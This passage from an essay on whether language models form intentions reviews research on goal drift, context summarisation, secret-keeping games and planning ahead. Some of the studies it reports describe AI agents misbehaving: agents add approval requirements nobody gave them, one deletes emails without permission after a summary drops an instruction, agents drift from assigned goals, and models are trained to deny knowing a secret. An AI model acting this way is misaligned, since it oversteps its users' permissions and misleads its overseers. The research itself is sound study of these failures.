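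They apply this to Williams's finding that features for rival outcomes can be active at the same time, which he took as evidence against commitment. People often pursue plan A in a way that keeps plan B available. Mara might keep the harbour pilot on call until noon in case the wind fails at dawn. An active "noon" feature could therefore be a sign of wavering or of prudence, and one would have to see what she does when the wind is good to tell which.

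Friedman and Duede recommend observing a model while varying its training, its instructions, the wording of the prompt, the tools it can use and how much earlier text it has. They also want severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. Asking Mara when she sails is not a severe test, because a model can copy the hour from her log. Their argument supports interpretationism's method more than its definition, because they are willing to leave open whether models have mental states.

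### Running the same evening many times

Sampling hundreds of continuations from the same transcript can measure Mara's dispositions directly. This isn't possible with a human captain, who lives through an evening only once.

The numbers in this example are invented. The transcript stops just after Mara writes "We sail at dawn" in her log. The program generates 200 continuations, each running until after sunrise, and Mara tries to leave at dawn in 172 of them, or 86%. The experimenter then deletes the log entry, and the program generates another 200. Mara tries to leave at dawn in 64 of these, or 32%.

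effect of the plan = 86% − 32% = 54 percentage points

With samples of this size, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the entry clearly matters. If the shares had been 95% and 94%, the entry would have made little or no difference, and something else, such as the tide, would explain why she sails at dawn.

The experimenter should count attempts to sail, because a storm might keep a determined captain in harbour. Where the transcript stops also matters, because the thirty lines after the log entry may include Mara's order to fill the casks, which could lead the model back to dawn even after the entry is removed. As a further check, the experimenter can replace the entry with a remark about the weather, or change "dawn" to "noon" and see whether her conduct changes to match.

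Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, ran a similar test on agents that use tools. When an agent's transcript grows too long, the program often has the model summarise its work, deletes most of the history and continues from the summary. Chu's agents sometimes added requirements that nobody had given them to their summaries, such as a need for approval before publishing a report. Chu restored each task to the moment of the summary and ran it four times with the invented requirement left in and four times with neutral filler in its place.

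In the first set of tasks, which used three small models, the agent asked for confirmation in 98% of runs with the original sentences and 59% with the filler. In a new set of tasks, the share fell only from 85% to 80% (126 to 119 of 148 runs), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the invented requirements in the new set seem to have come from an earlier request that the system had rejected. In one case, the agent asked for confirmation in all four runs with the original sentences and all four with the filler, but in none when Chu rewrote the sentences to say that publishing needed no approval.

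Deleting a sentence may therefore leave other grounds for the same behaviour in place. If Mara still sails at dawn without her log entry, the entry may still have influenced her behaviour when it was there. Changing the hour in the entry to noon would be more informative.

### How long agents keep a goal

Resampling measures the effect of a plan at one point in a story, while studies of goal drift follow an agent through a long transcript to see whether it keeps to its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, explicitly adopt Dennett's stance and make no claims about internal states. They had four models from 2024 manage the investments of a fictional firm, with instructions either to maximise profit or minimise carbon emissions. They then sent the agent emails and news articles that pushed it towards the opposite goal without ordering it to change.

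Their main score compares the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in an undisturbed run and in a run under pressure:

drift = share in the undisturbed run − share under pressure

A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2, and a rise counts as zero. When the instructions just stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. The scores fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other.

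In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then return to its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did well after 64 rounds of trading (more than 90,000 tokens), and its new investments never drifted from its goal in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Models were more likely to hold on to stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

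Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, these models did not drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when they took over a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, many of them drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Some of the others seemed to identify the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients.

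A character's consistency may therefore depend on the consistency of the transcript. If a weak model has written thirty scenes in which Mara dithers, a stronger one may continue the dithering even though "dawn" is still written in her log. But *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off as conversations got longer, in both artificial and realistic conversations, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled.

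### What survives a summary

Summaries are a harder test of persistence because they remove most of the original text. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied four advanced models on long research and programming tasks. Summarising earlier, and therefore more often, did not measurably change the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The goal survived summarising, and the agents could recover their progress from files on disk.

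Summaries preserved rules about how to do the work less reliably. In one set of tasks, the agent had to recreate a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and don't base the new version on the old one. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

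In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed how this can change an agent's behaviour. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was summarised. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction after the summary, the number fell to 13. In a broader test, summaries preserved only 17% of such instructions on average.

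Wang and colleagues also measure how much of an instruction's effect on behaviour survives:

effective retention = (C_summary − C_without) / (C_restated − C_without)

Here C is the share of cases in which the model complies, measured after a summary, without the instruction, or with the instruction restated after the summary. In the invented example, suppose Mara tries to leave at dawn in 45% of continuations from a summary, 32% without the plan and 86% with the plan restated after the summary. Effective retention is then 13/54, or about 0.24, so the summary has lost roughly three quarters of the plan's effect.

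Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, sampled 24 possible next actions at each decision point, without deciding in advance which actions to count. They measured how far the mix of actions differed from the mix with the full history, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.149 with an older summary followed by the recent steps word for word, 0.233 when a new summary covered the recent steps, and 0.289 when the recent steps were missing. The new summary thus preserved less than half of the effect of the recent steps, even though the agent could look up much of the information again.

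A summary of Mara's story might include her plan to sail but omit that it is a secret. She would then still fill the casks and cast off at dawn, but she would cheerfully tell the sailor about it the night before. An interpretationist would say that she still intends to sail but no longer intends to hide it.

Questioning her may not reveal such a loss. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, point out that an agent can state each of its goals and rules correctly on request without having all of them in its input when it acts. If a program supplied the sailing time on even steps and the need for secrecy on odd ones, Mara could answer correctly about each on the appropriate step, but she would never have both when she spoke to the crew. Perrier and Bennett propose scoring separately how often every part of a plan appears somewhere in a stretch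 of steps and how often all the parts are present at once.

The text that introduces a summary can present the agent's own plan as someone else's. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, this text begins "Another language model started to solve this problem". For an interpretationist, this matters only if it changes what the agent does, for example by making it more likely to abandon the plan.

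### Commitment or coherence

A steady pattern of behaviour may have a simpler explanation than an intention. Language models learn from mostly coherent texts, and a story in which the captain writes "dawn" and then sails at dawn is more coherent than one in which she forgets. Mara's 86% might result only from the model keeping its text coherent, rather than from any resistance to reconsidering the plan.

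Arike and colleagues found some evidence that agents drift from their instructions by continuing patterns in their own earlier behaviour. To test whether distance from the instructions caused the drift, they replaced the middle of the transcript with one token repeated to the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then replaced the agent's earlier messages and actions with random strings, and agents drifted more when the transcript kept more of the originals. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A tendency to continue patterns could also keep an agent on course if it only had to repeat its earlier choices.

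In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with hidden reasoning usually switched. Without hidden reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, as did Qwen3-235B, although no instruction to do so remained. A committed agent should respond when the reason for its plan is gone, and these two did not, even though their behaviour looks like persistence.

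An interpretationist can reply that a text may be coherent in more than one way. A model might repeat what Mara has said and done so far, or it might write what a captain who had made up her mind would do, which includes changing course when the harbour closes. Repetition is a real alternative explanation because it predicts different behaviour. If the model reliably wrote what a decided captain would do, Mara would behave as Bratman expects of someone with an intention, and an interpretationist would have no reason to deny that she has one.

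Suppose the tide slightly favours dawn, so that Mara usually sails then however the model produces her behaviour. One can add different events to the evening and resample each version. In one, the crew sing forty verses about ships that sail at noon, a trivial distraction that gives her no reason to wait. In the others, the merchant offers his small fee for waiting until ten, or a chain closes the harbour until noon. These invented figures show how often Mara would try to leave at dawn if she were committed to the plan, repeated the pattern of the text or decided afresh each time:

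| Event | Committed | Repeats the pattern | Decides afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Song about noon | 85% | 50% | 85% |
| Small fee to wait | 78% | 84% | 35% |
| Harbour closed | 2% | 70% | 2% |

The song and the closed harbour help distinguish a committed captain from one who repeats a pattern. The captain who repeats a pattern follows the song, although it is irrelevant, and ignores the closure, although it is decisive. As before, the fee distinguishes the committed captain from one who decides afresh.

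The drift studies hint at how real models would do. Arike and colleagues included irrelevant technical questions among their pressures. Menon and colleagues left these out after preliminary tests because they led to long exchanges without adding much drift. Arguments had more effect on the older models, especially when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, so these models were not simply repeating themselves. For example, an email about the needs of pension funds worked better than a blunt demand to change course.

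A drift score counts every departure from the goal as a failure, even if the agent had a good reason for it. An agent told only that its goal is to cut emissions might reasonably reconsider when it learns that pensioners will suffer. If it was also ordered to ignore everything else, its drift score might be zero because it obeyed that order. To measure commitment in Bratman's sense, a study would have to vary how good the new reason is and check whether the agent departs from the goal only when it should.

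## Whether a character can be committed to something it has not written

The agents in the drift studies had written goals, at least at the start. In two versions of Mara's story, the hour of sailing does not appear in the transcript when the sailor asks about tomorrow. In one, her hidden reasoning named dawn, but the program has since removed it, and only her order to fill the casks remains. In the other, she said "I have decided", but neither she nor any hidden reasoning ever named an hour. A human captain could be committed to dawn in either situation. Shanahan and colleagues denied that a chatbot playing twenty questions is committed to an unstated object in this way. Researchers have since tested models with games that require the model to choose something and keep it secret.

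### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, began with a simple game. The user asks the model to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without saying it. The next line of the transcript is a statement in the model's voice that it has thought of one. The user then asks whether the number is, say, 4, and the model answers yes or no. They asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, always in a new conversation.

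Suppose a player picks a number x before she hears the question, and answers honestly. She says yes to 4 only if she picked 4, so her chance of saying yes to 4 equals her chance of having picked it. The same goes for the other numbers, so:

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(x = 1) + … + P(x = 10) = 1

She may pick 7 much more often than 2, as people tend to, but the sum is still 1 because she always picks exactly one number.

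Of the 17 models, seven never answered yes, so their sum was 0, and four more had sums within 0.05 of 0. Only three came close to 1: Llama 3.1 8B with 0.98, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085, and Llama 3.1 405B with 1.195. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models estimate how likely a guess is to be right, and answer no because any single guess is probably wrong.

GPT-4o's sum for the range 1 to 10 was probably close to 1 by coincidence. A player who had picked a number would get a sum of 1 for any range, but GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 when it had to choose from 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it had to choose from 1 to 20. For 1 to 10, it said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%, and its sum differed from 1 by no more than chance could explain, which was about 0.11 either way.

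Even a sum of 1 would not prove that a player had picked a number. A player could instead roll a ten-sided die after each question and say yes only if it landed on 1. She would say yes to each number 10% of the time, so her sum would also be 1. If someone asked her about all ten numbers in one conversation, she might say yes to both 3 and 8. Huang and colleagues asked only one question per conversation, so their test would not distinguish her from a player who had picked a number.

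A sum of 0 is ambiguous too, because the calculation assumes honesty. A model that had a number but denied it, perhaps because the user had asked it not to say, would also score 0. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong sum can mean either that the model has no number or that it is lying. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to keep a secret word and deny knowing it.

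### The same words, the same state

The number game allows a stricter test than the sum. Huang and colleagues wrote the model's acknowledgement themselves and used the same words every time, so the network had processed the same text and computed the same activations before the question in every trial. If those activations included a choice of number, it was the same number in all 2,000 trials, and an honest player would always say yes to that number and never to any other. GPT-4o's answers don't fit this pattern, even though its rates of saying yes to each number add up to about 1.

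GPT-4o could have settled on 7 and sometimes answered wrongly, since it said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials when the researchers made sampling much less random. But it would then have settled on 7 in every game, which is more like having a favourite number than choosing one.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies the argument from identical transcripts to two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The user lists ten options and tells the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The test program inserts that reply. When the user later asks which option the model chose, the answers across games are spread over all ten. Every game has the same transcript up to that question, so no choice particular to one game could have existed before it.

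The same models could remember a secret choice almost perfectly, but in the original game they had none to remember. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov had the program sample a choice from the model's own probabilities and add it to the transcript, the model preferred that choice in about 99% of cases.

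Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen an option. If the prompt had supplied a reason, for example that the option had an even number, they gave that reason. If sampling had produced the choice, they gave a reason for whichever option had come up. So if the sailor asks Mara why she decided on dawn, a sensible answer is weak evidence that she had the reason before she named the hour.

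The argument from identical transcripts rules out a hidden choice that differs between two games with the same text, but not one that the network would make the same way every time. The scattered answers make a fixed choice like that unlikely for Gemma and Qwen in this game, but another model might behave differently. Because the reply was scripted, the models also had no chance to pick an option in hidden reasoning before saying they had.

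### Longer games

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model can answer a long series of questions as if it had one object in mind. They listed 60 objects, from a coffee bean to the Great Pyramid, and ranked them by volume, length, weight, density and hardness. They asked the model to pick one secretly and then answer up to 250 questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A trial failed as soon as none of the 60 objects fitted all the answers. GPT-4o got through all 250 questions in 13.5% of 200 trials, and GPT-4o mini in none.

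Many of these failures may have little to do with secrets. Telling GPT-4o at every step which object it had chosen helped, but it still passed only 21% of trials. When the researchers also gave it all the rankings, it passed 27.5% and contradicted itself in the rest. It evidently made many mistakes in comparing objects.

A player could also pass without choosing an object. She could avoid contradicting herself by keeping a list of the objects that fit her answers so far and giving only answers that leave at least one object on it.

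In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to observe the secret during the game. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which target it had selected, so that the original conversation continued without the question. In a game with ten numbers, the number GPT-4o reported changed at 43% of turns, even at temperature 0, which removes the randomness of sampling. A second model, acting as judge, nevertheless found no contradictions in GPT-4o's yes-or-no answers.

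Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to stay close to its first answer when repeatedly asked to name its target. The rate at which its answer changed fell from 37% to 14%, but the judge still found contradictions in every conversation. A model can therefore name the same target more consistently without using it to answer other questions. If Mara says "dawn" every time someone asks her privately, one still has to check whether she has the casks filled by then.

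Luo and colleagues treat the named target as the model's internal belief at that point in the game. Shkolnikov objects that the question is new text, and that the model may come up with a target only in response to it. In Shkolnikov's experiment, repeated questions produced similar changes when the model's transcript contained no secret, and almost no changes when it contained one.

Another test by Huang and colleagues shows how a model can succeed without having kept anything. It uses a magic trick in which the user tells the model to think of four numbers, repeat the list, move some numbers around, set one aside and discard others. If the model follows the steps correctly, the last remaining number always matches the one set aside. The model had to do all this silently and then report both numbers. Among models that did not reason first, the best, Llama 3.1 405B, reported matching numbers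 in 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, did so in all 150.

R1's replies to the earlier steps were again scripted, so it could not have picked its four numbers when the user asked. It must have picked them after the final question and then worked through the steps. Huang and colleagues call such reasoning a bypass, because it puts the numbers into text. A model that had learned how the trick ends could also pass the test by giving any number twice.

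### Asking the same character in several branches

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by letting the model write its own replies and asking several questions about the same game. In hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter, then fills in the letters the player guesses correctly.

After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted everything so far. They tested five words, including the one the model had revealed. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four.

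They also used a medical version, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a student asks about symptoms. They ran 50 conversations for each combination of game, model and type of memory. The table shows the percentage that passed when the program kept nothing private between turns, when it kept all the hidden reasoning, and when it kept only short private notes:

| Model | Hangman: nothing | Hangman: reasoning | Hangman: notes | Medical: nothing | Medical: reasoning | Medical: notes |
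|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

In hangman, keeping the reasoning raised the scores from 2–12% to 82–98%. Without the reasoning, GPT-OSS 120B often answered yes to several words, while GPT-OSS 20B tended to answer no to all of them, even the one it had revealed in another branch. The result did not depend on when the researchers split the conversation. With splits after two to eight turns, GPT-OSS 120B passed 8–18% of games without private memory.

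The medical results are weaker and harder to interpret. Keeping the reasoning barely helped Qwen3 32B, which passed 16% of conversations with it and 12% without. But this model often named the illness in the visible conversation, which Baldelli and colleagues count as a failure to keep it secret, even though the simulated patient may well have had an illness in mind.

The paper also describes a November 2025 game with Gemini 3 that closely resembles the version of Mara's story in which her reasoning is lost. A summary of the model's reasoning showed that it had chosen "galaxy", and its visible reply showed six blanks. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the model's new reasoning gave the word as "jungle", and Gemini said there was no A. The six blanks were still in the conversation and limited the second word to six letters. Similarly, Mara's order to fill the casks could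 limit what she says next without preserving the plan behind it.

### The impossibility proof

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that agents without private memory must fail at such games. It applies to any agent whose replies depend only on the visible conversation and chance. They define two things that a good host should achieve:

- **Hidden-state consistency.** There is some fixed secret for which every one of the host's replies is correct.
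- **Public underdetermination.** Until the rules of the game single out the secret, at least one other secret also fits the visible conversation.

They claim that no agent without private memory can guarantee both. The argument runs as follows, with two six-letter words as an example:

1. Suppose "planet" and "garden" both fit the conversation so far.
2. The player asks whether the word contains a P.
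3. If the secret is "planet", the host must say yes. If it is "garden", the host must say no.
4. The host's reply depends only on the visible conversation, which is the same in both cases, so its probability of saying yes is the same too.
5. That probability would have to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, which is impossible.

The third step wrongly assumes that either word could be the secret. A program that plays "planet" in every game needs no private memory, because it responds to a request for hangman by filling in the letters of "planet". All its replies are correct for one fixed word, so it meets the first definition. Until the player has guessed enough letters, other words still fit, so it meets the second as well. It would also pass the test with branches every time. The theorem is therefore false under the current definitions.

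Baldelli and colleagues require the host in their games to choose a secret, but their definitions don't say that the host must have been able to choose differently. They even note that a model without random sampling would arrive at the same secret every time it received the same prompt. They could still object that a program with only one word never chooses, but their definitions don't support that objection.

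The proof works if one adds an assumption, namely that the secret could have been different *given the same visible text*. One can then say how well a host without private memory could do. Let p be the probability, given the visible text, that the secret is one for which the right answer is yes. If the host says yes with probability r, then:

P(right answer) = r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

The host's chance of answering the question about P correctly is at most the larger of p and 1 − p. If "planet" and "garden" are equally likely, the host is right half the time, regardless of its strategy or how capable the model is.

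The assumption has to specify the same visible text because the host's choice of words could encode the secret, just as Mara's exact wording could indicate dawn or noon. The secret would then vary from game to game, and the rules of hangman would still allow either word.

When the researchers asked Gemini 3 whether it really had a word, it suggested a related method, which was to print a hash of the word at the start of the game. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from the word but hard to turn back into it. The player could use the hash to check the word at the end, but the host could not easily use it to recall the word, because the host would have to hash one word after another until it found a match.

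The repaired proof applies directly to Mara when the program has removed her hidden reasoning. She could have given the same order to fill the casks whether she planned to sail at dawn, at noon, or not at all. Her answer to the sailor can then match the lost plan no more often than a guess based on the visible text would.

The proof can't be used this way when Mara only says "I have decided" and there was never any hidden reasoning. Two runs with the same words also have the same activations, so Mara can't have secretly chosen dawn in one and noon in the other. She has settled on an hour only if the text leads the network to the same hour in every run.

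### A plan that the network can work out again

The program that always plays "planet" shows that a secret can last without anyone writing it down. The network may be able to maintain Mara's plan in the same way. If it infers from the story that she means to sail at dawn, and infers the same thing at every later token, the plan can guide her orders, evasions and preparations.

For this to work, the answer has to stay the same as the transcript grows, and the games suggest that it often doesn't. GPT-4o named different numbers after further questions, even at temperature 0. Favouring one word is not enough either. GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word, but without private memory it still failed 88% of its hangman games.

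Suppose the merchant offers Mara the small fee for waiting until ten only after she has said "I have decided". If the network works out her decision from the whole transcript each time the question comes up, the offer becomes part of the evidence. Mara might then tell the sailor that she had decided on ten all along. A plan that changes with every new reason is not a commitment in Bratman's sense, even if it always appears to be the original plan.

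But the network could also compute the hour while processing the words "I have decided". The activations for those words cannot change when the merchant speaks later, and the network can use them when it processes later tokens. Mara's unwritten decision could then stay the same despite the fee, even though a captain who was still undecided would choose ten.

One could test this by moving the merchant's offer. In one set of stories he makes it just before Mara says "I have decided", and in another just after. If she sails at ten in both, saying so did not commit her to an hour. If she sails at ten when the offer comes before her statement and at dawn when it comes after, the order matters, as it should if she made a decision.

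The second result would not show how the network produced it. The network might infer, only when the sailor asks, that a captain who decided before the offer would have picked dawn. To test whether it had stored the hour earlier, researchers could replace the activations at "I have decided" with those from a similar story in which the tide is right only at noon. If Mara then sails at noon, the processing of later tokens must be using the hour stored at those words. An interpretationist would not need this second experiment, since Mara behaves like a committed captain either way.

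### Secrets in the activations

Researchers have already found secrets inside networks, though these came from training. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes ways to read a secret word from the middle-layer activations of models trained to deny knowing it. One method compares these activations with the vectors the model uses for the words in its vocabulary. Another adds random noise to the activations, in the hope of disrupting whatever the model has learned about concealing the word.

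Such a model has a definite secret that appears nowhere in the conversation. This is good evidence that a secret can exist outside the words of the transcript, and it confirms that asking a model is a poor way to find out whether it has one. But the secret is in the weights and is the same in every conversation, as with the program that always plays "planet". Mara cannot acquire such a secret by making a decision, because the weights do not change while the model generates her story.

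The same methods could not find an unwritten choice specific to one run of Mara's story, because all runs with the same text have the same activations. At most, they could find an hour that the network already computes from the text. That would still be worth knowing, especially if the hour appeared in the activations at "I have decided" and editing it changed what she did in the morning.

### Private memory

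A character can have a secret that differs from one game to the next if the program keeps a private record. The simplest record is all of the hidden reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues found this effective in hangman, but the record grows quickly, so they also tried short notes. After each reply, the program calls the model again and gives it the reasoning and the reply so it can update the notes. The model then reads the notes before its next reply. In one game, the notes listed the secret word, "puzzle", the letters guessed so far and the number of lives left. The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning.

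Qwen3 32B passed 92% of hangman games when the program replaced the notes with a new version after every turn, but only 12% when the model had to decide whether to save anything. The model can think of a word and still lose it by not writing it down.

The content of the notes matters too. Baldelli and colleagues tested four existing memory systems, which store information from a conversation and retrieve it later. None passed more than 14% of hangman games with any model. One of them, Mem0, had saved the letters the player wanted to guess and the rule that the word must be English, but not the word itself. These systems recorded what the participants had said, which did not include the host's word.

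Losing hidden reasoning does less harm when the model can reconstruct what it needs from the visible text. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compares agents that keep their earlier reasoning with agents that lose it. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when the program dropped its earlier reasoning, and about 3,600 when the program kept it. The model may have been redoing work. Mara could likewise redo a calculation from a tide table in the transcript, but she could not recover an arbitrary choice of dawn over noon this way.

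Baldelli and colleagues say that standard chat interfaces discard hidden reasoning between turns. This was common when they ran their experiments, but many current systems can keep the reasoning. OpenAI, for example, offers developers one interface that drops it between calls and another that preserves it. The same model could therefore play a Mara who remembers why she ordered the casks filled, or one who doesn't, depending on which interface the developer uses.

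Private memory lets Mara keep a commitment that she has written down but not said. The sailor, the other characters and the user can't see her plan there, but she can still act on it because the network receives it as input, just as it receives her log.

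## Whether a model settles on an outcome or only leans towards it

In the guessing games, nothing a character says depends on her secret until someone asks about it. But a poet writing a rhyming couplet can think of a line's last word first and choose the earlier words to lead up to it. Researchers can therefore look inside a model for a word it has not yet written and check whether that word affects the ones before it.

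### The carrot and the rabbit

Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude, from which Williams took his output features, includes an experiment of this kind. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Under greedy decoding, it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have written a sensible line and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have planned "rabbit" from the start.

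The researchers traced the causes of "rabbit" back through a simplified copy of the network. Some important causes were at the line break, before the second line began, where features for the rhyming sound activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", through features for comparisons.

They then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with the end. They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, which made Claude more likely to end the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme. This worked only when they made the change at the line break.

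In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. One poem began with the moon's gentle light and normally continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which differs from the first word on. The injected word did not always fit so well, and another poem described a bot as "helpful and green". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or Claude may not always plan.

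### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Only Anthropic can repeat that experiment, because outsiders have no access to Claude's activations. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference:

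steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

They added this vector to the activations at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and let the model write the second line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a first line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one.

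Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a couplet's second line led up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the models fill in that word again without any sign that the line came from a couplet. All the models still chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

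In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of the effect. They attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually changed the next word only near the end of the second line. In four couplets, copying only these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. The model therefore seems to look up the rhyme when the rhyming word is due, much as the coding model went back to its task list.

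Steering towards a particular word was harder. When Maar and colleagues tried to switch a line's last word between "night" and "light", they could change the word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. These models seem to prepare the sound of a line's ending more firmly than the exact word.

### Preparation or by-product

A network can compute something that helps with later words without computing it for that purpose. If Mara has the water casks filled because the crew are thirsty tonight, the full casks will also help if she sails at dawn, but she didn't fill them for the voyage. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the network computes something now because it will help later, even if it doesn't help the current prediction. Breadcrumbs are results that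 the network needs for the current prediction and that happen to help later ones.

Training can produce pre-caching because the error at a later token also changes how the network processes earlier ones. The total training signal is:

sum over all i and all j ≥ i of ∂(error at token j) / ∂(weights as used at token i)

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, and those with j > i reward preparation. Wu and colleagues trained some networks, which they call myopic, without the j > i terms. If a myopic network does as well as an ordinary one, preparation adds little.

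The first experiment used a task that called for preparation. A small network received a series of random numbers and usually had to return the latest one, x. With probability p, it instead had to return the sum of sin(10x) for the ten preceding numbers. That sum is hard to compute all at once, so it helps to compute each sine as its number arrives. When p was 0.01, a given sine had about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed. The ordinary network still learned to compute the sines in advance, and its error was 0.096. The myopic network's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 it would have scored by always answering zero.

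On ordinary text, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in the small model GPT-2, but a noticeable amount in the larger Pythia 2.8B. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. It describes a simple predictor that uses Gemma 2's activations to predict words up to five places ahead. The predictor relied more on features that served the model's current prediction than on those the model had computed for later use.

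Reading a future word from a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network has prepared it. But a breadcrumb can still guide what comes next. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) had models complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right continuation is "an accountant". A feature for "accountant" helps the model predict the next token, "an", so it could count as a breadcrumb, yet it also makes the model choose an article to suit a word it hasn't written. The "rabbit" features are similar if they already influence the first word of the line. Whether a feature is a breadcrumb depends on why the network learned to compute it, but to find out whether it guides the text, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the text changes.

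### How far ahead models plan

Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if it meets two conditions. An internal state must cause the model to produce a certain word or idea later, and the same state must cause the model to write words that lead up to that word or idea. A model that is already preparing to write "Austin" when it writes "is" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" meets the first condition but probably not the second, since it would write "is" whatever the capital was.

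The researchers tested Qwen 3 models of increasing size. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a" in the accountant task, while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Some of the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed to write "an", but wrote it much more often when the researchers multiplied the activations of features such as "accountant" by five.

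In couplets, even the largest of these models planned little. The rhyme had little influence on how it began the second line, and it drew on the end of the first line only when the second was nearly complete. Steering it towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, and it normally rhymed 60% of the time. But when Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it produced that rhyme no more often in lines written under steering than in the original ones.

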